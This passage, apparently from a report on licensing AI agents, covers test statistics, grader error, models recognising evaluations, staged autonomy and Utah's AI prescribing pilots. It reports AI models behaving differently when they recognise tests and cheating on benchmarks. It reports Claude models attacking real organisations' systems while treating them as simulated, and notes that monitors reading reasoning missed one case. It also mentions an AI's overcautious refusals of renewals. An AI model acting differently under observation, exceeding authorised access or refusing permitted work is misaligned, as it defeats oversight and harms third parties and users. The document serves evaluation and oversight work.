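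Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues that attacking a model with a few hand-picked prompts can find weaknesses but can't show how often failures occur. Broadwater instead takes prompts from a structured list of risks and repeats each one many times at different randomness settings. Models with similar scores after a few runs sometimes had substantially different failure rates after many. Broadwater treats the repeated answers as independent and concedes that the uncertainty estimates may therefore be optimistic.

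A licence needs evidence from both random sampling and red teaming. The company can estimate how often the agent makes its own mistakes, such as misreading an amount, by testing it on a sample of ordinary invoices. The rate of successful fraud depends on how many fraudsters try and how quickly they learn, which no test of the agent can measure. If a red team's attack succeeds, even after 10,000 attempts, that is enough reason to fix the fault or remove the permission that made the attack harmful. If the red team finds nothing, the company learns only that those people couldn't break the agent with the time and tools they had. That result doesn't put an upper limit on fraud losses, so the company still needs to limit how much a successful attack could cost.

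### When the grader is wrong

All these calculations assume that the grader scores every run correctly. If it misses 1% of harmful runs at random, the bound from 2,995 clean runs rises only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to 1.01 in 1,000 (0.001 ÷ 0.99).

False alarms at the same rate have a much larger effect. If p is the true failure rate, s the share of harmful runs the grader catches and f the share of harmless runs it flags, then

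measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the grader flags 1% of harmless runs, an agent that really fails once in 1,000 runs will have a measured failure rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Only one flag in 11 would be a real failure, so people have to recheck the flagged runs.

Current studies of cheating generally deal with false alarms first. UK AISI revised its automatic monitor several times to reduce them, then used known examples of cheating to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. It describes the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating its tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others. These figures show that models cheat, but licensing an agent requires an upper bound on how often it cheats, which they don't provide.

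Reviews of test logs could miss many cases of cheating. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, whereas 37.1% of the passes in Kouremetis's own audit under ordinary instructions involved cheating. The gap doesn't show how much NIST's review missed, because one figure is a share of logs and the other a share of passes. Differences in models and test conditions may also explain part of it.

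Running the same grader several times and taking a vote corrects few of its errors, because it tends to repeat the same mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings would have. Adding a different kind of check may help more. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems: a language model as judge, extra tests hidden from the agent, and a program that detects changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

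The company could also have people reread a random sample of the runs the grader scored as clean. If they reread 300 and found no missed failures, the upper bound on missed failures would be 1% of all runs scored as clean, ten times the company's limit for all wrong payments. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, they would have to reread nearly the whole test.

Testing the grader on runs known to be harmful takes much less work. If it catches 299 out of 299, the company can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of harmful runs of that kind. But if all 299 are misdirected payments, the result doesn't show whether the grader would catch an agent sending confidential price lists to a competitor.

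## Whether test results hold when the agent recognises the test

Even when a grader scores every run correctly, the scores only show how the agent behaved during the test. If the agent recognises the test and behaves differently in real use, a clean test record does not describe its behaviour there.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This ability does not by itself invalidate a test. An assessor needs to know whether the model can tell a test from real use, whether it considers unprompted that it may be in a test, and whether it then acts differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it, and a model can do one without the others.

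### Telling a test from real use

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked each one questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Each model's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that called the transcript a test.

They report each model's success as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

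The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed models, the newest did best. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Li and colleagues credit Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement, which used 1,000 transcripts and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. Larger models also seem to recognise tests better. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined the internal activity of 15 open models and found that this ability grew steadily with the number of parameters.

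Part of a high score can come from features unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in the scores of real transcripts depended on which model had produced them. All the models they asked rated the work of Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, so a study's ranking of models can change with its choice of transcripts. Using a fixed set of questions also understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

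The type of task is another clue to whether a transcript is a test. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but 56% of the real ones, and the rest are agent tasks. A program that labelled every chat a test and every agent task real would score about 0.60 with no other information.

Small models often react to a prompt's format when judging whether it is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 37 open models recognised tests. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When an exam-like format no longer indicated a test, the AUROC of one version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing.

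Larger models rely less on format to recognise a test. In Singh and Chaudhary (2026), *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters concerned formatting and artificial details. At around 12 billion parameters the share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons were that the model remembered a benchmark or inferred the prompt's purpose. Rewording a test may therefore hide it from a small model but not from a larger one, which can still notice that a real customer would not make the request.

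### Recognising a test without being asked

Nobody asks the invoice agent whether an invoice is real, so developers search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models made such remarks extremely rarely in its tests, but says the models likely sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

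UK AISI measured both in early 2026, when it checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, a report on a model's tests that accompanies its release:

| Model | Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | Recognises a single test when asked | Mentions being tested unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 15% | 11.4% |
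| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests, but an assessor who looked only at the last column would conclude that it was the least aware. The 2.3% is a lower bound on how often it noticed. The 45.5% may be too high, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test.

Another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, tests models for deception and scheming. It found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, but the model often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model without substantial further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their summary that this testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

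Apollo saw high rates of such remarks and UK AISI saw 2.3%, although both tested early versions of the same model. The scenarios probably explain the difference. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the surroundings were. An agent might therefore accept a rough imitation of an accounts office but become suspicious if five suppliers in a row changed their bank details.

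### Acting on it

Studies disagree about how much recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or removed them. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), these changes had at most small effects on the models' answers. If that held for every agent, an assessor could largely ignore whether an agent recognises the test.

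Effects were larger in other experiments. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which similar edits to the reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. Bharadwaj reports that UK AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire found that newer open models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly, a method called steering. Anthropic recorded the internal activity of Opus 4.6 after a statement that it was being tested in a simulated conversation, and again after a statement that it was just having a conversation. The researchers used the difference between the two recordings as a direction associated with being tested, and suppressed it while the model took safety tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating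 with people who wanted to misuse it. Steering with random directions had much smaller effects, so disturbing the model's activity does not by itself explain the result.

Three other ways of defining the direction also had little effect. Misbehaviour stayed near zero under all of them in separate tests for blackmail, framing people for crimes and sabotaging research. The FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content.

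Anthropic offers two explanations for its own result. Opus 4.6 may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspicion of being tested may be part of how it spots people with bad intentions, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real fraudster, and suppressing the suspicion would make it look worse than it is.

One reason for the disagreement may be that a model can still recognise a test after its remarks about being tested are removed. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to annotate their code more often in tests than in real use. They resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, yet the model still used the annotations 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model the remaining gap was 65 points. Because the models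 were deliberately trained to behave this way, the figures show that behaviour can depend on unspoken recognition, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

The direction of the effect also varies. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. A model that behaves better when the prompt mentions a grader may therefore just be reacting to a sign that the answer matters.

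Some models clearly behave differently in some tests when they recognise the test, and the effect ranges from almost nothing to tens of percentage points. An assessor therefore has to measure the effect for the particular agent or assume the worst case.

### Mistaking real use for a test

A model can also mistake real use for a test and do harm because it treats the consequences as imaginary. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

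In July Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, but it corrected this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Researchers re-ran it from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make the surroundings look more real. It acknowledged a greater risk of harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

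Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it would act differently outside one.

Anthropic saw no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release. None of those tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated. When Anthropic later built a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems. The models in the original incidents had been instructed to attack a target and ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely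 in ordinary use.

Most agents will never receive such instructions, but any agent may meet real tasks that look artificial. If the invoice agent mistook one real invoice in 100 for a test and carelessly paid one in ten of those to the wrong account, these mistakes alone would reach the company's limit of one wrong payment in 1,000. When asked in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models mistook transcripts of real use for tests about half the time.

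This error is easier to find than good behaviour put on for a test, because an agent that is careless when it recognises a test will fail some of its trials. The company can test for it by adding signs of a simulation, such as a supplier called Example Ltd, to some invoices and checking whether the agent takes the same care as usual.

### How much recognised trials count

Suppose an agent never fails when it recognises a test, however often it fails in real use. The trials it recognises then say nothing about use. If it recognises a share d of n trials, the effective number of trials is

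n(1 − d)

At 90% recognition, 3,000 clean trials count as only 300. They support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, instead of 0.1%.

| Share of trials recognised | Effective number out of 3,000 | Upper bound (95%) | Clean trials needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.20% | 5,990 |
| 90% | 300 | 1.0% | 29,950 |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% | 299,500 |
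| 100% | 0 | None | No number is enough |

This reduction comes on top of the one for correlated runs of the same scenario.

The tester needs to know only how many trials the agent recognised, not which ones. When d is high, though, a small error in d changes the upper bound substantially. If the agent recognises 95% of the trials instead of 90%, the effective number of trials falls from 300 to 150 and the upper bound doubles from 1% to 2%.

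The trials that the agent doesn't recognise as tests must also be a fair sample of real use. Suppose the agent fails to recognise 300 of 3,000 test invoices as tests, and all 300 are routine because it can tell that the fraudulent ones are made up. The company then has some evidence about how the agent handles routine invoices, but none about how it handles fraud when it believes the money is real.

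The formula covers the worst case, in which recognition prevents every failure. If recognition prevents only a share s of the failures that would otherwise occur in recognised trials, the effective number of trials is n(1 − ds). With 90% recognition and s at one half, 3,000 trials count as 1,650 and support a bound of 0.18%. If recognition changes nothing, s is zero and all 3,000 count. The disagreement between Knecht and colleagues and the steering studies is in effect about s, which can change the bound tenfold.

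### Why an AUROC is not the share recognised

The share of tests a model recognises, d, depends on how well the model ranks tests above real tasks and on how suspicious it must be before it treats something as a test. A published AUROC measures only the first, so it can't be used as d.

Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.89, the highest that Li and colleagues found, and its scores for tests and for real tasks follow two bell curves of equal width. A model that calls something a test only when it is nearly certain will miss most tests. A more suspicious one will recognise nearly all of them, but will also mistake many real tasks for tests:

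| Real tasks mistaken for tests | Tests recognised (d) | Effective number out of 3,000, roughly | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 2,170 | 0.14% |
| 10% | 67% | 980 | 0.31% |
| 50% | 96% | 120 | 2.4% |

The same AUROC is compatible with all three rows, and the upper bounds differ by a factor of 17.

UK AISI's results for Opus 4.6 show the same difference. The model correctly chose the test from a pair 80% of the time, which is the task an AUROC describes, but it recognised only 45.5% of single tests. An assessor who used 80% as d would count 600 of 3,000 trials, while one who used 45.5% would count 1,635.

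Even the 45.5% is only a rough guide to d, because it describes answers to a direct question about UK AISI's own simulations, and the company would need a figure for its own test invoices. Li and colleagues treat answers to direct questions as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Such answers therefore give a cautious value for d if the model answers honestly, but nobody has yet found a way to check whether it does.

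### Volkswagen's defeat device

A machine that recognises every test can pass them all and still behave differently in use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting the cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

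Even if a laboratory had repeated the official test 3,000 times, it would have had no effective trials of how the cars behaved on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road results by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran, and investigators who knew what to look for could find it in the code. A language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, for instance if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that resemble tests. No one could discover this by reading the billions of numbers that make up the model. However, experiments on language models have mostly found partial and inconsistent effects, unlike the reliable switch in Volkswagen's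 software.

A stricter test of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who interferes with a system only after it is certified.

### Tests built from real work

The most direct way to address test recognition is to give the agent real tasks. For the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic took 9,000 random requests that its staff had made to its coding agent, reran them with the new model and found no sabotage. If the requests were independent and the check would have caught any sabotage, this supports an upper bound of one case in 3,000 requests. The bound applies to the kind of work Anthropic's staff gave the agent, and it needs no adjustment for invented scenarios that a model might recognise, because the requests were real.

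Tests built from real conversations can still contain clues that they are tests. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the new model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style remained noticeable. Even after a new model had rewritten the last nine messages, conversations started by GPT and Gemini models still looked more like tests than those started by Claude models.

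Agents are harder still to test because they act as well as answer. The invoice company can replay last year's e-mails, but it cannot pay last year's bills again, so it has to connect the agent to a simulated bank. The agent may notice that something is wrong when it checks an account balance or looks up a recent payment. The company could instead run the agent on today's invoices and have the real payment system hold each payment until a clerk approves it. The invoices, suppliers and balances would then be real, but if the agent can see the approval step, it could still behave differently once the company removes that step.

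Rare events are the hardest to test this way, because even 3,000 real invoices might include no fraud attempts. If the company adds invented ones, it brings back the artificial cases that the agent is most likely to recognise. Using messages from real fraud attempts would help, if the company has kept enough of them.

A tester can also remove obvious cues that make the agent suspect a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions that led models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness of being tested, even in capable models. The company can safely remove such instructions only if the agent will also run without them in deployment.

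### Measurements inside the model

Instead of asking a model whether it recognises a test, or searching its reasoning for signs that it does, an assessor could try to detect recognition in the model's internal activity. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns this activity into a score for how test-like a situation is. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that such probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models they examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each model. But a prompt's score had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned being tested when it responded to that prompt. For most of the models, a random direction in the internal activity predicted these mentions about as well as the probe did.

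That leaves open whether the probe or the written reasoning was wrong, because nobody knew which prompts the models had recognised as tests. To create a case where this was known, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the recognition in its reasoning. The model marked 99.7% of questions from a general-knowledge exam, 14.8% of real users' conversations and only 0.2% of scenarios in which an agent is tempted to misbehave.

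Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the mark before it appeared, using the model's activity. They tested ten probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activity into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about the activity. None was reliable. They consider this an easy case, because the model relied on conspicuous clues. An assessor cannot yet use such measurements to count the trials a model recognised.

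Steering might still help by making models less likely to recognise tests. Singh and Chaudhary took 200 prompts that small models strongly associated with testing. Suppressing the internal signal changed the models' verdict from testing to real use in 27% of cases on average, rewording the prompts did so in 48%, and doing both did so in about 70%. If the same held for a company's trials, d would fall from 100% to about 30%. But the company would then have tested an altered model on altered prompts, and would have to show that the unaltered agent fails at the same rate.

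It may be harder to stop larger models from recognising tests. When Anthropic suppressed the testing signal in Opus 4.6 during its blackmail scenario, the model almost stopped mentioning tests, but its internal activity still showed signs fairly often that it recognised the test. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside licensing body may not have.

An assessor without such access can check whether the agent behaves differently in trials that look more like tests. Kaplan (2026) used this check in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of how further training changes a model's behaviour. The model's behaviour changed as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, so Kaplan found no sign that recognition had affected the results, but could not rule it out. The check takes little work, but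 it would miss the problem if the agent recognised every trial as a test. It also has little statistical power when failures are rare, because if the agent doesn't fail in either group, the assessor has no failures to compare.

### Observation after the licence

The road tests that exposed Volkswagen measured cars already on sale. A licensing body can likewise require checks on the agent's real work after release. The company could pick payments at random for a clerk to check once the agent has acted, so that nothing in the invoice reveals which ones will be checked.

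Suppose the agent passed 3,000 trials but recognised most of them as tests, and its true error rate is 1% of payments. If a clerk checks a random tenth of its 50 payments an hour and catches every error in that sample, the clerk will find the first wrong payment after about 20 hours on average. The agent will have made about ten wrong payments by then. That number is tolerable if the errors are duplicate payments to known suppliers, but perhaps not if the money went to fraudsters.

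Random checks also take time to show that an agent is good enough. At five checked payments an hour, the company would need about 25 days without an error to support an upper bound of one error in 1,000 payments. Unlike with the 3,000 trials, the company wouldn't have to reduce the count of these payments to allow for recognised tests, as long as the agent doesn't mistake the checking for a test.

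Automatic monitors can check every action, but some rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic found that new monitors designed to read its models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. For the invoice agent, the safest check is to compare the bank's records with the suppliers' confirmed account details, without relying on the agent's explanations.

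## Granting autonomy in stages

Checks on an agent's real work can begin before it has a full licence. Under a staged licence, the agent starts on real tasks with a person approving each result, and it gains permissions as its record grows. These tasks come in the same proportions as in actual use and include situations that nobody thought to test. Limits on what the agent may do keep the harm from its mistakes tolerable.

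Suppose the company lets its invoice agent make 3,000 payments of at most $500 each without approval. An agent that gets one payment in 100 wrong would lose at most $15,000 on average. With a limit of $50,000 per payment, the same agent could lose $1.5 million. If the agent handles small and large invoices the same way, the company learns as much from the small ones, so it makes sense to start with those.

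### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah began applying this method to medicine in 2026. The state can waive a rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the profession's regulator agrees, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In the first pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. The patient photographs the old label and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The AI then approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets out the stages. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October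 2025.

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions. The AI may treat only mild to moderate acne, with drugs applied to the skin. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's stages.

| Physicians review... | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
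| Every case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two physicians each |
| Every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| A sample | 5% to 10% a month | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |

Nolla advances by meeting a performance standard, whereas California's phases for driverless cars require a certain distance driven. Nolla's AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. A severe adverse event at any stage pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back full physician review. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm that its AI causes, which gives the company its own reason to be careful.

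Doctronic's agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. It originally let the company advance after 250 cases in total. The drug list runs from vitamins to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. A total of 250 cases would average little more than one per drug and might include no blood thinners. The state has since changed the rule to 250 prescriptions in each group of medications, so with ten groups Doctronic would need 2,500.

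In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state kept it running and set up a joint working group with the board.

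### What agreement with physicians measures

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the request. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician found it so, the figure rises to 97%. Doctronic would meet Nolla's 95% pass mark only on this second measure.

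The 97% figure is too high because only disputed cases had a second reading, which could only raise it. If both physicians had been required to approve, the figure could not have exceeded 91%.

A disagreement does not always indicate a safety problem, since a physician may just want to ask one more question. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says Doctronic rated the disagreements as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

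Agreement does not guarantee safety either, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physicians would probably miss it too. The state considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records in the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The physicians also work for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

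### What a clean stage supports

If physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 patients, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the bound falls to 0.6%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would make 600 in all and lower the bound to 0.5%.

Nolla needs only 95% agreement to advance, so physicians could disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions. That result would support an upper bound of 10% on the disagreement rate. The threshold is still a useful filter, because an AI with a true disagreement rate of 10% would pass about 6% of the time, while one with a rate of 3% would pass about 92% of the time.

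Meeting the requirement of no serious adverse events shows much less. If one patient in 10,000 suffered such an event, a group of 500 patients would have none about 95% of the time. The absence of events shows even less in the first stage, because the physicians should stop a dangerous prescription before the patient receives it.

The state also requires that the AI miss no "hard stops", the rules that keep it from treating certain patients, such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. If one applicant in 20 should trigger a hard stop, 100 applicants include about five. If the AI catches all five, the upper bound on the share it misses is still 45%. Testers can get a much lower bound by running the AI on hundreds of invented patients who should trigger a hard stop, and the state says that independent auditors stress-test these rules.

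Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. A hundred live patients add little to that number, but they help show whether the results hold in real use. If the AI made errors with 5% of real patients, there would be a 99.4% chance of at least one error in the first 100.

### What a review sample detects

In the last stage of each pilot, physicians check only a sample. If the error rate is p, the chance that k random checks include at least one error is

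1 − (1 − p)^k

With 50 checks a week, the results are:

| Error rate | Chance of finding an error within five weeks | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 23% |

Fifty checks a week are therefore enough to find a bad agent quickly but nearly useless for enforcing a limit of one error in 10,000. The table also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who makes 50 checks a week but misses a fifth of the errors has the same chance of finding one as a perfect reviewer who makes 40.

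The company notices a problem sooner if it makes more checks, but the number of errors made by then depends on the share of work checked. In the earlier example of a clerk who checks a random tenth of payments, an average of ten errors occur by the time the clerk finds one, whatever the error rate. The invoice agent makes 8,400 payments in a week of continuous work, so 50 checks cover 0.6% of them. On average, the agent would make 168 errors by the time the reviewer found one, which would take two weeks at an error rate of 1%.

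Sampling a fixed percentage is a weak check when volumes are low. If Nolla issues 100 prescriptions a month with a 1% error rate, a 10% sample is ten cases and has only about a 10% chance of including an error. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, the chance is 63%.

Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in its second phase, but the agreement calls for checking all of them. If reviewers check 100 of the phase's 1,000 patients and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for that phase will be 3%, instead of the 0.3% they would get by finding no errors in all 1,000.

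A reviewer can concentrate on the cases where an error would do the most damage. For example, the company could check every payment to a supplier whose details have recently changed, and a small random sample of the rest. The random sample is necessary to find errors in payments that nobody considered risky.

### Building confidence from past operation

How much further the agent may go after a clean stage depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. Under the (n+1)/(n+m+1) rule, an assessor who starts from ignorance should put the chance of another equally long clean run at only about half, which would hardly justify a second stage.

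Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini describe a method they call bootstrapping in their paper on past safe operation. Evidence from before the launch, such as tests and verification, must first justify some confidence that a small amount of operation will be free of accidents. If no accidents occur, the assessor becomes more confident and can allow a larger amount of operation, and so on.

In a simple version of the argument, θ is the assessor's prior confidence that the agent never fails. If the agent can fail, it completes one trial cleanly with probability r. After n clean trials, the chance of m more is

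[θ + (1−θ)r^(n+m)] / [θ + (1−θ)r^n]

The assessor does not know r and so uses the value that gives the lowest result. For a next stage as long as the previous one and 90% prior confidence, the worst case is a flawed agent that had about an even chance of getting this far. The lowest chances of a clean next stage are:

| Prior confidence that the agent never fails | Next stage as long as all earlier use | Next stage ten times as long |
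|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |

Stages should therefore grow slowly when the earlier evidence is weak. With 50% prior confidence, the risk of failure is up to 17% when doubling the amount of use and up to 40% when adding ten times as much.

The argument holds only if the prior confidence rests on evidence other than the clean record and the agent stays the same. The new stage must also contain the same kinds of work, so more cars on the same streets would qualify but a first winter in a snowy city would not. Finally, the operator must learn of every failure. If one occurs, the assessor can no longer believe that the agent never fails and needs a new argument before continuing.

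### The cost of waiting

While a regulator waits for more evidence, people continue to suffer harms that the agent would have prevented. In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated road deaths across a wide range of possible futures and found that early introduction nearly always saved more lives, in many futures hundreds of thousands more.

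A simplified example shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose driverless cars replace half of all human driving, and crashes in that half now kill 15,000 people a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 1,500 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 13,500. Suppose also that developers would need 15 years to reach the 90% level by testing alone, but only ten if the cars were put on the road at the 10% level. Compared with waiting, early introduction would save 82,500 lives over the 15 years, 60,000 of them because the cars improve faster.

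If the cars take 15 years to improve whether or not they are introduced early, the gain from early introduction falls to 22,500 lives. If they are actually 10% more dangerous than human drivers and stay that way for all 15 years, early introduction causes 22,500 extra deaths. The case for early introduction therefore depends on the cars improving and on the regulator knowing how safe they are at the start.

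The regulator cannot know from a count of deaths whether cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing this with 80% statistical power takes about 51 billion miles of driving.

A staged licence limits the harm done if the regulator wrongly judges an agent safe. A fleet needs to drive 795,000 miles to show a lower injury-crash rate than human drivers. Over that distance, cars twice as dangerous as human drivers would have about six injury crashes instead of three. Three extra injury crashes are a serious harm, but far less than such cars would cause if they were allowed on every road.

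Doctronic makes a similar argument to Kalra and Groves. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. These figures suggest that delay could harm patients, but they do not show how many deaths an AI that renews prescriptions would prevent. After three months, the state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

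### How supervision changes the record

When a clerk stops a wrong payment that the agent proposed, the company loses nothing, so its losses depend on both the agent and the clerk. To assess the agent alone, the company should count every wrong payment the agent proposes. Waymo did something similar when it simulated what its cars would have done without the safety driver.

That count is reliable only if the clerk is paying attention. A clerk who has approved 2,000 correct payments in a row may stop reading them. The company can test for this by planting wrong payments in the queue and having the bank block any that the clerk approves. If the clerk catches 59 out of 59, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the clerk catches at least 95% of such errors.

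An agent's record also depends on which cases it chooses to handle. Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28% of prescriptions, so its 91% agreement rate covers only the cases it was willing to approve. Physicians considered 31% of its refusals on clinical grounds too cautious, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more. If that share holds for all refusals, the adjustment could lead the AI to approve about another 9% of all requests. About one approval in nine would then be of a kind that the AI used to refer to a physician, which the 91% rate does not cover.

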